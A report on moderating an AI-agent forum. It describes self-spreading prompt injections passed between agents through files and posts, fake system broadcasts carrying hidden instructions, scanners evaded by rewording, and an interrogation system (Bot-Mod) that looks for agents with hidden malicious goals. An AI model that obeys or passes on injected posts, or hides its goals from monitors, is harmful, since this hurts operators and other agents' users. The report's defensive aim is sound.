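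In groups of 30 agents with three planted files, infection reached 60% to 80% of agents for Luna and 90% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents infected early passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and that average dropped below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Of the infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an agent wrote it. Resetting an agent's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the agent could read the file again.

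These results show what a determined attacker can achieve under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, and tuning it for Luna took 4,002 development runs. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when only about a fifth of the attacks were reaching a second agent. Posts may also spread attacks less effectively than work files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes an earlier study of coding agents in which an attack sent through social posts never got past the first agent. However, it also cites an OpenAI report of injections that emerged during adversarial training and copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, though their effects stayed within simulated tools.

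### A test on Moltbook itself

The closest evidence from a live forum comes from Zenity Labs' 2026 study *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, covered in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*. The company published posts linking to its own harmless web page and, in less than a week, recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

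Zenity Labs calls these addresses unique agents in one passage but elsewhere attributes the activity to hundreds of agents. Counting addresses is a poor way to count agents, because several agents can share an address and one agent can change addresses. The company also doesn't know how many agents saw the posts. If a thousand agents acted on them, that could be 1% of 100,000 readers or half of 2,000, which would imply very different values of R.

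Opening a link is also weak evidence that an agent will obey harmful instructions. An agent on a discussion forum may open a link to find out what a post is about, and its model may still refuse a harmful command on the page. The test does show that text from strangers can make many agents contact an outside server, which several of the attacks above require.

Before the campaign, Zenity Labs tested different posts on its own agents, which ran GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored crude injections and spam, but responded to stories, open questions and posts about agents' own configuration. This is consistent with the large share of social engineering among the attacks counted earlier. A filter that looks only for typical injection wording would miss many of the most effective posts.

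Some agents republished variations of Zenity Labs' posts. The company links to three examples but gives no total, so its study can't show whether the message would have kept spreading after the campaign ended. The company's own accounts also supplied much of the early momentum. They cast 14 of the 35 upvotes on one post.

### Defences and who can apply them

The table lists the main defences with measured results. The figures for written rules, command restrictions and sandboxing come from AgentWorm tests on four models, in which the attack succeeded 65% of the time without any defence.

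| Who acts | Defence | Measured benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Suspend accounts that repeat a post | Forced Zenity Labs to vary its posts | Reworded posts got through |
| Platform | Scan skills | No catch rate measured | *MalSkills* found 262 unreported malicious skills in three registries with security checks |
| Operator | Add written safety rules | Success fell to 55% with general rules and 37% with the most specific | More than a third of attacks still worked |
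| Operator | Restrict commands | Harmful commands fell from 71% of trials to none | The instruction still spread in 70% of trials, down from 76% |
| Operator | Run tools in a sandbox | Saving, execution and spread all fell to zero | Useful changes to the agent's files may also be lost |
| Operator | Filter what enters memory | Caught all infected memories from the main *Share-Borne AI Virus* attack | Flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions |
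| Developer | Train models to resist | Success ranged from 40% to 84% across five models | Attackers can keep searching for wording that works |

#### What the platform can do

Only the platform can protect every reader at once, but it often has little time to do so. Zenity Labs found that a new post stayed visible in Moltbook's list of recent posts for about five to ten minutes, and for less than a minute during heavy spam. Most human moderators would remove a harmful post too late to halve its readership. Automatic scanning before publication is fast enough, but it delays honest posts that it wrongly flags. Removing spam also keeps every remaining post visible for longer, including harmful ones.

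Scanners that look for known patterns are easy to evade. Zhang, Wei and colleagues adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, an agent system that checks skills against more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original versions of the attack every time but flagged nothing in three reworded versions. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw, partly because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it. Limiting how much untrusted text an agent reads can therefore help even when scanning fails.

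Quarantine, which holds a post back until someone has checked it, causes fewer delays if the platform uses it mainly for posts about to reach many agents. In the 30-agent groups, perfectly blocking the 20% of infected agents that spread the most would have prevented 69% of transmissions. An R of 2.1 would then fall to about 0.65, if the platform could identify those agents in advance and others didn't take their place.

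After removing a post, the platform can use its logs to warn the operators of agents that fetched it. Warning the agents directly is riskier because attackers can imitate the warnings. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried to make an agent publish a fake system broadcast with hidden instructions for its readers on a simulated version of Moltbook. Emailing the operator at a confirmed address avoids that problem, but most registered Moltbook accounts have no confirmed owner. The works discussed here don't measure how much warnings help.

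Warning an agent's operator does not help when the operator is the source of the harmful instructions. *When Agents Talk* describes early campaigns of this kind, in which people got around Moltbook's agent checks to publish hidden instructions in bulk.

#### What operators can do

Written rules are the easiest defence for operators to add, but a model may still follow the harmful text instead. Even the most specific rules, which barred agents from changing their own configuration at a stranger's request, reduced attack success by only 43%. If they reduced R by the same proportion, an R of 2 would fall to about 1.1 and the message would keep spreading. Halving the number of readers as well would lower R to about 0.6, and the spread would die out. Partial defences are therefore worth combining, though the added benefit may be smaller when they stop the same attacks.

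Sandboxing runs an agent's tools in a temporary, isolated environment. It worked in the AgentWorm tests because the agent couldn't permanently change its configuration. But a sandbox that still allows posting wouldn't stop an agent from reading a post and repeating it during the same visit, since this doesn't require saving anything. Operators can also require approval for posts that contain links or installation instructions, or let the agent contact only listed websites. Such a list would have blocked both the outside service in *Share-Borne AI Virus* and the visits to Zenity Labs' page, but it would also prevent the agent from opening most links that others share.

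Few operators seem to use the stronger controls. Among the configuration files that Zhang, Wei and colleagues examined on GitHub, none of the 36 backups or 14 active deployments had command restrictions or a sandbox enabled. Careful operators may be less likely to publish their files, so the true rate of use is probably above zero. Inconvenience is one obstacle; one operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before lowering the security setting. Another report described a fault in which permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all commands.

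Cleaning an infected agent should include its configuration and skills as well as its memory. *Taming OpenClaw* suggests restoring an earlier saved state. This works only if that state predates the infection, and it erases anything useful the agent has learned since. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes locking important configuration files and preventing an agent's free-form summaries from becoming trusted memories. If operators clean their agents before the platform has removed the remaining copies of the harmful instruction, the agents may pick it up again at their next check-in.

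#### What model developers can do

Developers can train models to treat posts as information to assess and to take orders only from the operator. Labels that show where text came from may help, but they worked poorly alone in early tests. Lee and Tiwari found that marking messages as coming from another agent cut the success of attacks by only 5%. A second method, which inserted special symbols into other agents' text, still let through 76% of attacks after the researchers adapted their approach. The two methods together stopped every attack in the test. However, the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones may defeat such defences.

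Automated attacks are now part of training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of common robustness tests, but earlier ones were highly vulnerable to the new attacker. A high score on a standard test is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe on an open forum. Operators choosing a model should ask how it performs against attackers that adapt to it and can try several times.

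OpenAI doesn't expect training to solve the problem completely, and has acknowledged that attacks on its browser agent may never disappear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. In its advice on designing agents, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits what the worker can give away. Similarly, an agent that reads a public forum can do less damage after a successful injection if it runs without access to its operator's email, payment details or main memory.

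## Judging and removing individual posts

Even if every operator followed that advice, some harmful posts would get through, and moderators would have to decide what to do about each one. They can do this in six steps: write a rule, run new posts through a content filter, read doubtful posts in context, question the agent, choose a sanction, and hear any appeal. Each step usually takes more work per post than the one before it, so it should handle fewer posts.

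Suppose an agent in a cryptocurrency community compares four digital wallets and recommends one. A written rule forbids undisclosed advertising. The filter passes the post because nothing in its wording is abusive. A moderator who reads the account's history may find that eleven earlier comparisons all recommended the same wallet. If the account is too new to have a history, the moderator can ask the agent how it chose the wallet. The moderator may then label the post, remove it, warn the operator or suspend the account. The operator can appeal, perhaps with proof that the agent tested all four wallets.

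The rule has to be specific enough to apply to a post like this. Moltbook began with five simple rules. After Meta bought the site, legal terms replaced them and made operators solely responsible for what their agents do, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. That clause establishes who is responsible for the wallet post, but it doesn't help a moderator decide whether the post is advertising.

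Moderators also can't count on other members to do the work. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms on Moltbook.

### Moltbook's first moderator

In its first days, Moltbook left most of this work to one bot. Platformer reports that Schlicht set it up using OpenClaw and named it Clawd Clawderberg. ETV Bharat's *Moltbook: A Social Media Platform Similar To Reddit* (2026) says the bot welcomed new agents, made announcements, removed spam and banned accounts that broke the rules. Schlicht told NBC News that it also shadow-banned abusers, which means it hid their posts without telling them. "I have no idea what he's doing," Schlicht said of the bot, according to Mint's *What is Moltbook?*

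His description shows how much power the bot had but not how well it used it. Judging that would require a log of its removals and a check of a random sample. The site's front page is weak evidence that the bot moderated poorly. On Moltbook's first Saturday, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the top posts in *Welcome to Moltbook*. Four of the first eight promoted crypto tokens, and another was a test post with no comments. The bot may have left the promotions up because no rule forbade them. Hackerclaw's flood of slogans came that same afternoon and stayed up long enough for researchers to collect it. A working posting limit could have prevented that burst, but a moderator that acts after publication could not.

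A moderating bot is also an attractive target for prompt injection, because it has to read strangers' posts, including the worst ones, and can ban accounts. A platform can limit the damage by letting the bot hide a post for a few hours but leaving bans to a person. Shadow-banning makes mistakes harder to correct, because operators can't appeal a ban they don't know about. Their agents also keep using tokens on posts that nobody reads.

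### Questioning an agent

A platform can hold an agent's post until the agent answers a moderator's questions, much as Moltbook already does with its maths puzzle. It can question thousands of agents at once and ask each one many questions without drawing complaints. This would rarely work with people, who may be asleep, take offence or never reply.

The answers may be unreliable, though. The platform can't see what produces them, so an operator could send the questions to a different model or type the replies. Even an honest agent, if it wrote the post in a fresh session and saved no notes, has no record of its reasons a week later and may invent some. Questions therefore work best when the platform asks them at the moment of posting and attaches the post.

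*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a system that questions an agent to infer its hidden goal. It handles posts that have already passed a content filter, and it doesn't see the agent's instructions.

#### Five possible intents

Bot-Mod assumes that every agent has one of five intents. Organic contribution means taking part in the discussion with no hidden aim. Subtle promotion steers readers towards a product while seeming neutral, and narrative pushing does the same for a political or ideological position. Elicitation uses seemingly routine conversation to get others to reveal credentials or settings, or to carry out actions. Spam is irrelevant material written to sound helpful.

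The team arrived at these types by having GPT-5-mini label posts from seven Moltbook communities and then whole account histories. People grouped the results. The model's instructions for reading a history are also useful to human moderators. Under them, harmless early activity followed by a change of agenda is a strong sign of malice.

Bot-Mod classifies every intent except organic contribution as malicious. It therefore gives an undisclosed advertisement the same label as a request for passwords, and a platform that uses the system should set different penalties for the two.

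#### The first estimate

Bot-Mod first shows a moderator model, the small open model Qwen3-8B, only the post and asks it to name the most likely intent. Bot-Mod reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the five labels, which carries more information than the single label the model would output.

These raw probabilities are far too confident. Bot-Mod raises each one to the power 1/7.86 and rescales them to add up to 1. A ratio of 99 to 1 between two labels, for example, shrinks to about 1.8 to 1. A further small adjustment keeps every intent's probability above zero. The result is the prior, the estimate before any questions are asked.

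#### Questions and scores

Bot-Mod then asks up to three questions. The first is about process, such as how the agent decided where to post and what it did next. In the second, Bot-Mod requests links and threads that a moderator could check. In the third, it confidently claims that the agent is serving some outside goal and invites the agent to correct the claim. Bot-Mod picks one of four wordings at random for each question, so there are 64 possible combinations of the three questions.

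Bot-Mod scores an agent's answer by how predictable it is under each of the five goals, not by whether it sounds innocent. It opens five fresh sessions of the moderator model and assigns the model a different goal in each. It then feeds the agent's answer into every session and measures the probability the model assigns to each token. If the answer is more predictable under the elicitation goal than under the honest goal, it counts as evidence of elicitation.

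One correction is necessary, because some goals make the model rate almost any answer as probable. Bot-Mod subtracts the score that a typical answer to the same question gets under the same goal. The researchers estimated these typical scores by pairing answers from their training data with other agents' posts, so the scores carry no information about the agent under review. The update is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (answer's score − typical score))

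Here the score is the average log-probability per token, and β is a weight that the team fitted at 15.4. That weight is large enough that one intent's odds against another triple if the answer's tokens are, after correction, about 7% more probable under the first intent.

Bot-Mod stops questioning an agent after three questions, or sooner if the probability that the agent is honest, or the probability that it is malicious, reaches 98%. It flags the agent if the combined probability of the four malicious intents is at least 50%.

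#### A worked example

Take an agent whose post looks fairly ordinary, and consider only two intents. The prior odds are 3.5 to 1 for honest posting over elicitation, which gives elicitation a 22% chance. Suppose each of the three answers is three times as likely under elicitation. The chance of elicitation rises to 3/6.5, or 46%, after the first answer and to 9/12.5, or 72%, after the second. After the third it is

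3³ / (3³ + 3.5) = 27 / 30.5 ≈ 88.5%

Bot-Mod would flag this agent without reaching its 98% threshold, which would take five such answers. The calculation also treats the answers as independent evidence, although they come from one conversation. If the second and third answers mostly repeat the first, 88.5% is too high.

### How well questioning worked

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on agents they had built. GPT-5 wrote each agent's instructions, which gave some agents a hidden goal. Three small models wrote posts and replies under those instructions and also answered Bot-Mod's questions. One test set used the seven communities from the training data, and the other used six new ones, including philosophy, politics and travel.

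The main measure is a composite F1 score, with 70% of the weight on separating malicious agents from honest ones and 30% on naming the right intent for those caught. An F1 score combines recall with precision (the share of flagged agents that are malicious) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

| Method | Composite F1, familiar | Composite F1, unfamiliar | False positive rate, familiar and unfamiliar |
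|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the post in one step | 0.601 | 0.600 | 5.5%, 9.2% |
| Small classifier trained on the data | 0.591 | 0.519 | 9.6%, 8.9% |
| AgentXposed, an earlier questioning system | 0.500 | 0.492 | 23.9%, 25.4% |
| Bot-Mod's questions, with a model judging the answers | 0.655 | 0.661 | 14.0%, 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 9.1%, 7.0% |

Bot-Mod caught 67% of malicious agents in familiar communities and 58% in unfamiliar ones. Labelling the post in one step caught 50% and 54%, respectively. Asking the model to reason step by step and asking it to criticise its own verdict each lowered the composite score.

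Much of Bot-Mod's gain comes simply from questioning agents. In unfamiliar communities, its lead over a model that just read the same answers is within the margin of error. That model separated malicious agents from honest ones slightly better there, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many honest ones. The main benefit of Bot-Mod's elaborate scoring is therefore fewer false flags on honest agents.

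Questions helped most with comments, which are short and contain little information on their own. Most of the mistakes were also on comments. In familiar communities, Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 14.6% of honest comments and 3.6% of honest posts. The rate for comments matters more on a site with several times as many comments as posts.

A platform could save money by asking fewer questions. Bot-Mod asked an average of nearly three questions per item and called the moderator model about 18 times. At Moltbook's recent rate of 10,000 posts a day, that would be about 180,000 calls a day, not counting comments. Lowering the stopping threshold from 98% to 90% cut the average to 1.8 questions without making the basic honest-or-malicious verdict worse.

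#### Where it falls short

Bot-Mod was weakest on elicitation, the intent most dangerous to an agent with access to email and files. Eliciting agents' answers gave it little evidence in familiar communities and were slightly misleading in unfamiliar ones. Getting three answers that each triple the odds, as in the example above, would be unusually lucky. Bot-Mod also labelled only 21% to 30% of spam agents as spam, though other methods caught no more than 7%.

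The results depend heavily on the moderator model. With Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B as the moderator, the false positive rate rose to between 24% and 40%, even after the team refitted the system for each model. A platform would need to measure the rate again whenever it changed models.

Bot-Mod chooses from a fixed list of intents, so it has to assign any new kind of malice to the nearest existing type. The list has no category for an honest agent that does harm by accident, such as one that passes on an instruction it picked up from someone else's post. When the researchers told malicious agents to act harmlessly under questioning, Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them than before. However, all the agents ran on models with seven or eight billion parameters, and Al-Lawati and colleagues leave stronger, intentionally misaligned agents to future work.

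"Intent" here mostly means the operator's instructions. *When Agents Talk* points out that an operator can configure an agent to spread spam or manipulation through ordinary posts. If questioning reveals such a goal, banning that agent achieves little, because the operator can give the same instructions to another.

### Why most flags can be wrong

About 43% to 45% of the items in the Bot-Mod tests came from malicious agents. The share is usually far lower on a real forum, so at the same error rates, a larger share of flagged posts would be false alarms.

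Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts are malicious, a little above the earlier estimates for Moltbook's most serious category. Suppose also that a filter catches 80% of the malicious posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Malicious posts | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 160 malicious posts and wrongly flags 490 harmless ones. Its precision is 160/650, or about 25%, so automatic removal would delete about three harmless posts for every malicious one. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag only 40 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

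Bot-Mod's precision in familiar communities was 85% in the tests, but it would fall to about 13% if 2% of posts were malicious. If the forum also wants to remove advertising and spam, which are more common, precision would fall less, to about 62% at a prevalence of 18%.

A second check on the flagged posts can clear most of the harmless ones. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 128 of the 160 malicious posts and only about 25 of the 490 harmless ones. Precision rises to 84%, but the share of all malicious posts that the forum catches falls to 64%. In practice, the mistakes overlap, since a post that misleads one model will often mislead another. A second model of the same family may therefore add much less than a human reader or a look at the account's history.

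Bot-Mod is meant for the posts that passed the filter. In this example, only 40 of those 9,350 posts are malicious. At its error rates for familiar communities, Bot-Mod would catch about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 845 harmless posts. Questioning may still be the only step that can find a well-hidden advertisement or request for credentials. But a platform that uses Bot-Mod this way should treat a flag as a reason to watch an account, and should not remove anything because of a flag alone.

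Human review is also limited by time, since 650 flags a day at two minutes each take almost 22 hours. A moderator with less time can start with the posts that could do the most damage, such as those asking for credentials or linking to skills, and leave suspected advertising until later. Moderators who record each week how many reviewed flags were right would notice a fall in precision before operators start complaining.

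### Choosing a sanction

Little direct evidence shows which sanctions work on a forum of agents. Two simulations of human social networks, with language models as the users, provide some indirect evidence.

#### Warnings and bans

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) presents COSMOS, a simulator that runs the same conversations twice, with the same users, topics and random choices, but applies moderation in only one run. Any difference between the runs therefore comes from the moderation, including its indirect effects on users who reply. Moderators on a real platform can't make this comparison because they see only one of the two outcomes.

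The simulation had 30 users with personalities based on data from real Reddit users. An automatic scorer rated each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.6 triggered moderation. The researchers compared a standard warning, warnings tailored to each user by a model, and bans after different numbers of violations. They repeated the experiment five times.

The standard warning had almost no effect on total toxicity, which changed by between −6% and +5% depending on the run. Personalised warnings worked better when the model could choose its own tone, reducing toxicity by 8% to 11% in four runs but not in the fifth. Versions that required an empathetic or authoritative tone were less reliable.

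Banning users at their second violation cut total toxicity by roughly half, but it also removed 45% of all content. Harmless texts made up 27 of those 45 percentage points. The average remaining text was only about 13% less toxic than before, so the strict ban reduced toxicity mostly by shrinking the network. Banning users at their ninth violation removed only 4% of content but lowered toxicity by just 4% to 7%.

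COSMOS places each warning directly in the simulated user's memory, but an OpenClaw agent on a forum may never save the message, and would then start its next visit as if it had never been warned. Even if the agent saves the warning, it may still have instructions from its operator to promote the same wallet. A moderator should therefore send the warning to the operator too, and check whether the agent's next few posts change.

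#### Delays, amplifiers and labels

In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) studied how posts spread on the social network Bluesky. Huang collected three hateful posts, each shared by about 2,200 to 2,900 accounts, and one harmless entertainment post with about 3,900 shares. To simulate the spread, Huang gave GPT-4o-mini a profile of each user and had it predict how likely that user was to share each post.

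| Intervention | Effect on hateful posts | Effect on the harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the post for 5 to 30 minutes | Less than 1.5% of sharing activity prevented | Not given |
| Hold it for six hours | 42% less spread on average | 13% less |
| Remove the 10% of users most engaged with toxic content | 7.5% to 12.9% less on dense networks, more on a sparse one | 5.7% less |
| Add a warning label | One post spread 29% to 48% more; the other two changed little or grew slightly | Less spread in 8 of 15 versions |
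| Allow only direct shares of the original | 11.7% less | 74% less |

The last result follows from how the posts had spread in reality. Between 84% and 93% of the hateful posts' shares came directly from the original, compared with 26% for the harmless post, which spread through long chains. Cutting the chains therefore mainly reduced sharing of the harmless post.

Huang judged that removing the amplifiers gave the best balance. But the reduction of 7.5% to 12.9% is close to the 10% of users removed, so these figures don't show that removing amplifiers works better than removing users at random. The method also punishes accounts for their past behaviour before they have shared the post in question.

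Six hours is too long to hold every post on a forum where agents discuss current events. The simulation tested only the delay, without any review, so a short hold can still be worthwhile if somebody reviews the post during that time.

Huang links the effect of labels to the "implied truth" effect, in which warnings on some posts make people more inclined to believe posts without one. A simpler explanation may be that a notice in the prompt just changes the number the model predicts. In that case, the result would be poor evidence about people but somewhat more relevant to agents, which also read labels as part of their input. A forum could test the effect on agents by labelling a random half of its borderline posts and comparing how many agents repeat the labelled and unlabelled ones.

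#### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user's behaviour is a model's prediction, which can depend on how the researcher words the question. Huang first asked the model to play each user and decide whether to share a post. It often refused, so the simulated sharing rate was 0% to 5% for hateful posts and 92% for the harmless one. Asking the model to predict the user's behaviour instead removed much of the problem. A finding this sensitive to wording needs to be checked against real behaviour before a moderator relies on it.

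Neither study made that check for sanctions. Fidone and colleagues say people still need to assess how closely the reactions of COSMOS's simulated users to moderation match real ones. They also estimate that about 7% of its texts were nonsense. Huang calls the intervention results hypotheses rather than validated policies. Huang's simulated networks could reach only 8% to 24% of the hateful posts' real audience, even if every follower shared them, so the intervention percentages describe a small part of the actual spread.

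The simulations also leave out the tactics of determined operators. Users in COSMOS don't open a second account after a ban, study the filter to reword a post, or ask friends to complain about a moderator. A ban that removes half the toxicity in a simulation might remove much less where anyone can create a new account in a minute.

### Appeals

Moderators need an appeal process because, as the base-rate example shows, even a reasonable filter can be wrong about most of what it flags. Meta's handling of human accounts shows how appeals can be inadequate. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people often have to appeal such bans to more AI. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the board has concerns about due process.

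On an agent forum, an agent's operator is the natural person to appeal a moderation decision. Letting agents appeal for themselves would also cover accounts that no operator has claimed, but an agent can easily write a hundred persuasive appeals. Allowing one appeal per decision, and limiting the total per operator, would keep the number manageable.

To contest a decision, the operator needs to see the rule, the post and the reason for the decision. Bot-Mod's scores would be of little use for this, because an average log-probability gives the operator no specific claim to dispute. The questions and answers are more useful, because the operator can show that a link the agent listed was real, or that the "outside goal" was a research project the agent had openly declared.

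The share of appeals that succeed is useful only alongside the number of appeals. If few succeed, the original decisions may be sound, or the reviewers may be repeating them. A platform can find out which by adding known mistakes to the appeals queue and counting how many the reviewers correct.

### Rules given to a model as a prompt

Many platforms now use a language model to apply their written rules to each post. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this policy-as-prompt in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. Moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining a model, and they no longer have to read disturbing posts all day.

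Neumann and colleagues argue that moderating by prompting a language model nevertheless weakens a community's control over its own rules, partly for technical reasons. Instructions from the company that developed the model rank above the moderators' prompt, so they can override a rule that looks absolute. The model may also misread a rule or follow a prompt injection in the post it is judging.

The larger worry for Neumann and colleagues is the effect on volunteer moderators, who learn what a rule means by arguing over hard cases and revise it when the community changes. If a model handles those cases, the volunteers lose practice and the arguments stop. Moderators may start to rewrite rules so that the model can follow them, even if the new wording suits the community less well. Some will keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, and members then can't see the rules that govern them.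 A model also can't be held responsible for a wrong decision. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions.

This argument relies on earlier research. It includes no new experiment and no comparison of communities before and after they start using a model to enforce their rules. The loss of expertise is plausible but unmeasured, and volunteers who no longer have to remove routine spam might spend more time on hard cases.

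The main reply is that no group of volunteers could have read everything posted on Moltbook. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows over 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments across 17,900 communities within about a month of launch. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 37,500 hours, or more than 230 people working full-time for a month.

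That reply is weaker when there are fewer posts. Moltbook's recent 10,000 posts a day would take about 28 hours to read at the same speed, which four people could manage if they ignored the comments. A limit on comments would reduce the remaining work. The volume of posts is a good reason to let a model sort them, but not to let it make the final decision on the few hundred that lead to bans.

The objection applies more strongly to a chat server or discussion site where people already settle their own rules than to an agent-only forum, where few members are people who would lose practice in self-government.

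Moderators who do use a prompt can keep some control over it by publishing the rules in the form the model receives and keeping a dated copy of every version. Before changing a rule, they can run the old and new prompts over the same thousand posts and read every post whose label changes. If a new sentence meant to stop fake giveaways also makes the model flag forty honest questions about wallets, they will find out before any operator has to appeal.

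## Relying on agents to police each other

On many human forums, members do much of the moderating themselves. They vote bad posts down, warn newcomers and argue with people who break the rules. If agents did the same, a platform would need less filtering and fewer human moderators. For this to work, the forum would need norms, meaning rules of conduct that members follow and enforce on each other, and the enforcement would have to change what rule-breakers do next.

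Four studies of Moltbook's first weeks seem to contradict each other on whether agents police each other, but they measured different things. Two report that agents enforce norms, one finds no sign of it, and one finds that agents hardly influence each other. None of the studies tracked whether agents changed after receiving a warning.

### Cautionary replies

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked whether agents push back when a post urges them to act. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained a term from a list of commands and recommendations, such as "do", "use", "run", "should" or "how to". The list matched 7,173 posts, or 18.4%. This share is a poor guide to risk, since a post saying "I use Claude" would match.

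Manik and Wang sorted the comments by keyword too, counting those with wording such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. These comments made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, while insults were rare under both. They call the difference significant, but they show the rates only in charts and report no statistical test.

The keywords also can't show whom a reply opposes. If one agent posts "do not run this skill" and another answers "agreed, very risky", the method records a norm-enforcing reply to an action-inducing post, although the two agents agree. Security warnings were common on Moltbook, so cases like this could explain some of the difference. Post length could also explain some of it, because a long post is more likely to contain a listed word and gives repliers more to object to.

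The sample has about one comment for every seven posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about five comments per post, so most replies are probably missing. Manik and Wang also describe Moltbook as having no central moderation, but its moderating bot was already removing spam and banning accounts. Agents probably warn each other sometimes, but the study can't show how often, or whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a warning.

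### Shared habits and complaints

*MoltNet* defines a norm as a recurring kind of post. The researchers took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped each community's posts by meaning, and showed a language model the ten most typical posts from each group. The model identified a clear norm in 406 of the 861 groups (47.2%), and 130 communities (68.8%) had at least one.

By this definition, a community flooded by a script has a norm, even if its members don't expect or defend the template the script repeats. Posts for creating and trading tokens under a scheme called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of all posts in the data, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. They all carry the same machine-readable signature, which the researchers used to check the model's judgements. The judgements matched the signature almost perfectly, but that only confirms that the model can recognise a template.

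The evidence on enforcement comes from complaints about token posts, which spread into 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The researchers found 886 different posts in these 160 communities that discussed the tokens in ordinary language, and 305 of them (34%) were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Agents complained in 21 of the 47 affected communities (45%) and in another 30 that the tokens had never reached.

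Some agents object to unwanted posts, but they made only about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts. The complaints were separate posts, so the account responsible may never see them, and a script that only creates tokens wouldn't read them. *MoltNet* doesn't test whether token posts became rarer where agents complained.

### Downvotes and leaked data

The simplest sanction open to a Moltbook agent is a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3.16 million upvotes on posts, and only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. They say downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit.

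Downvotes also did little to single out the worst accounts. The ten accounts with the most harmful items received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes for each downvote. The ratio across all accounts was about 189 to 1, so these ten received fewer downvotes than average relative to their upvotes. One account, with 99.1% of its output labelled harmful, received 165 of the 218 downvotes, while another, with 93.9% labelled harmful, received none. The harm labels come from the doubtful method described earlier, so some of these accounts may be less harmful than they look, but the scarcity of downvotes does not depend on the labels.

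Personal data also stayed in public view. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched posts and comments for typical patterns and found 1,237 different email addresses, 806 internet addresses and 55 possible passwords, though some of the email addresses may be public or invented. They tested several kinds of access key and found none that worked, although some may have expired before the test. They argue that this material persists because agents don't flag it, vote it down or enforce norms.

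Their evidence for that is narrower than the claim. It comes from votes and from a classifier that looked for arguments between posts and replies and labelled only 0.01% of the links as conflict. The classifier learned from human debates and could easily miss a polite correction such as "great post, though you may want to replace that key". *MoltNet* searched for complaints and found 305. This team didn't search for them, so its finding of "no evidence" doesn't contradict that result.

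The same data suggest that a warning might achieve little even when an agent writes one. Of all posts, 59.6% drew no comments, and 91.4% of authors whose posts did draw comments never wrote in their own threads. An author can read replies without answering them, but Moltbook's check-in instructions didn't tell agents to look at replies to their posts until about 1 March.

### Whether agents change

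A sanction works only if it changes behaviour, and Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, came closest to testing that. Their data run to 8 February. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the highest-scoring three and the lowest-scoring three. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to its successes or its failures:

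net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

A positive result means that the agent moved towards what had earned votes. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost completely, and both centred on zero.

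A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's writing moved no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. The shifts looked much the same when the researchers measured them against random posts from the same day.

Both tests need long posting histories, at least 20 posts for the first and 40 for the second, while the average author in the data had written about 7.5. The results therefore describe a very active minority, which probably includes many scripts. Votes may also have been too sparse to learn from. More than half of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger data set had no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" three of ten posts may often have had nearly the same score. The tests also measure only what an agent writes about, so an agent that stopped publishing its owner's email address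 but kept to its usual topics would count as unchanged.

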